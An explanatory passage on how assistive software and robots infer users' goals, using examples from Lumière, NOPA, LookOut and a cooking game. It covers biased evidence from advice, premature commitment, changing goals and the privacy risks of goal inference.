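This doesn't solve the problem in the Lumière experiments, where users' actions were responses to the advice. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a user wants to make a chart. Without advice, she has a 50 percent chance of opening the chart menu if she wants a chart and a 5 percent chance if she doesn't. When she opens it, the probability that she wants a chart rises to 81 percent. If the program has just suggested a chart, her chances of opening the menu might be 80 and 40 percent, and the probability that she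 wants one should rise only to 46 percent. To make this correction, the designer needs data on how people respond to help, including wrong help. People may also stop giving signals. One of Javdani and colleagues' participants never steered along one axis because the robot was already moving that way.

Another danger is committing to one goal too early. NOPA avoids this by handing over the plates, and LookOut by showing a whole week. Such partial help leaves more work for the person, and too much caution misses chances to help. In Fern and colleagues' cooking game, the version that waited until one recipe was much more probable than the rest saved 54 percent of the players' actions, while the bolder version saved 64 percent. The assistant should still be cautious where a wrong action is hard to undo. For example, Fern and colleagues didn't let their assistant pour ingredients into the bowl,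 because nobody could take them out.

People also change their minds. Fern and colleagues assume that the goal stays the same throughout a task, so their assistant would treat actions taken towards an abandoned goal as evidence against the new one. In Lumière, the evidence from an action fades as the user does other things. In a simple version of this, the logarithm of the odds halves after every five actions. Evidence that favours tea by 10 to 1 then favours it by 3.2 to 1 after five actions and 1.8 to 1 after ten. With equal priors, the probability of tea falls from 91 to 64 percent after ten actions. If the woman still wants tea, the assistant has discarded good evidence and may have to ask her a question it could have avoided. NOPA proposes new goals when the old ones no longer fit the person's actions, and can return objects that the person no longer needs, though this takes extra trips.

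The same methods can reveal things a person wants to keep private. Someone who compares rents, opens a blank letter and searches for notice periods may be planning to leave a partner. An assistant that offers to help with the move, or even asks "Are you moving out?", could reveal this to anyone who can see the screen. If correct help gains 5 points but exposure loses 10, acting is worth −5 even when the goal is certain, so no confidence threshold is high enough to justify it.

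A designer can limit inference to goals the user has agreed to, delete the probabilities when the task ends, or have the assistant help only on request, as LookOut did in its manual mode. Each of these protections makes the assistant less useful. It can't prepare help for a goal it isn't allowed to consider, and without a record of earlier sessions it has to relearn the user's habits and skills. Excluding private goals also makes the remaining ones look too probable, so the list of possible goals needs a "something else" entry that the assistant doesn't try to explain.
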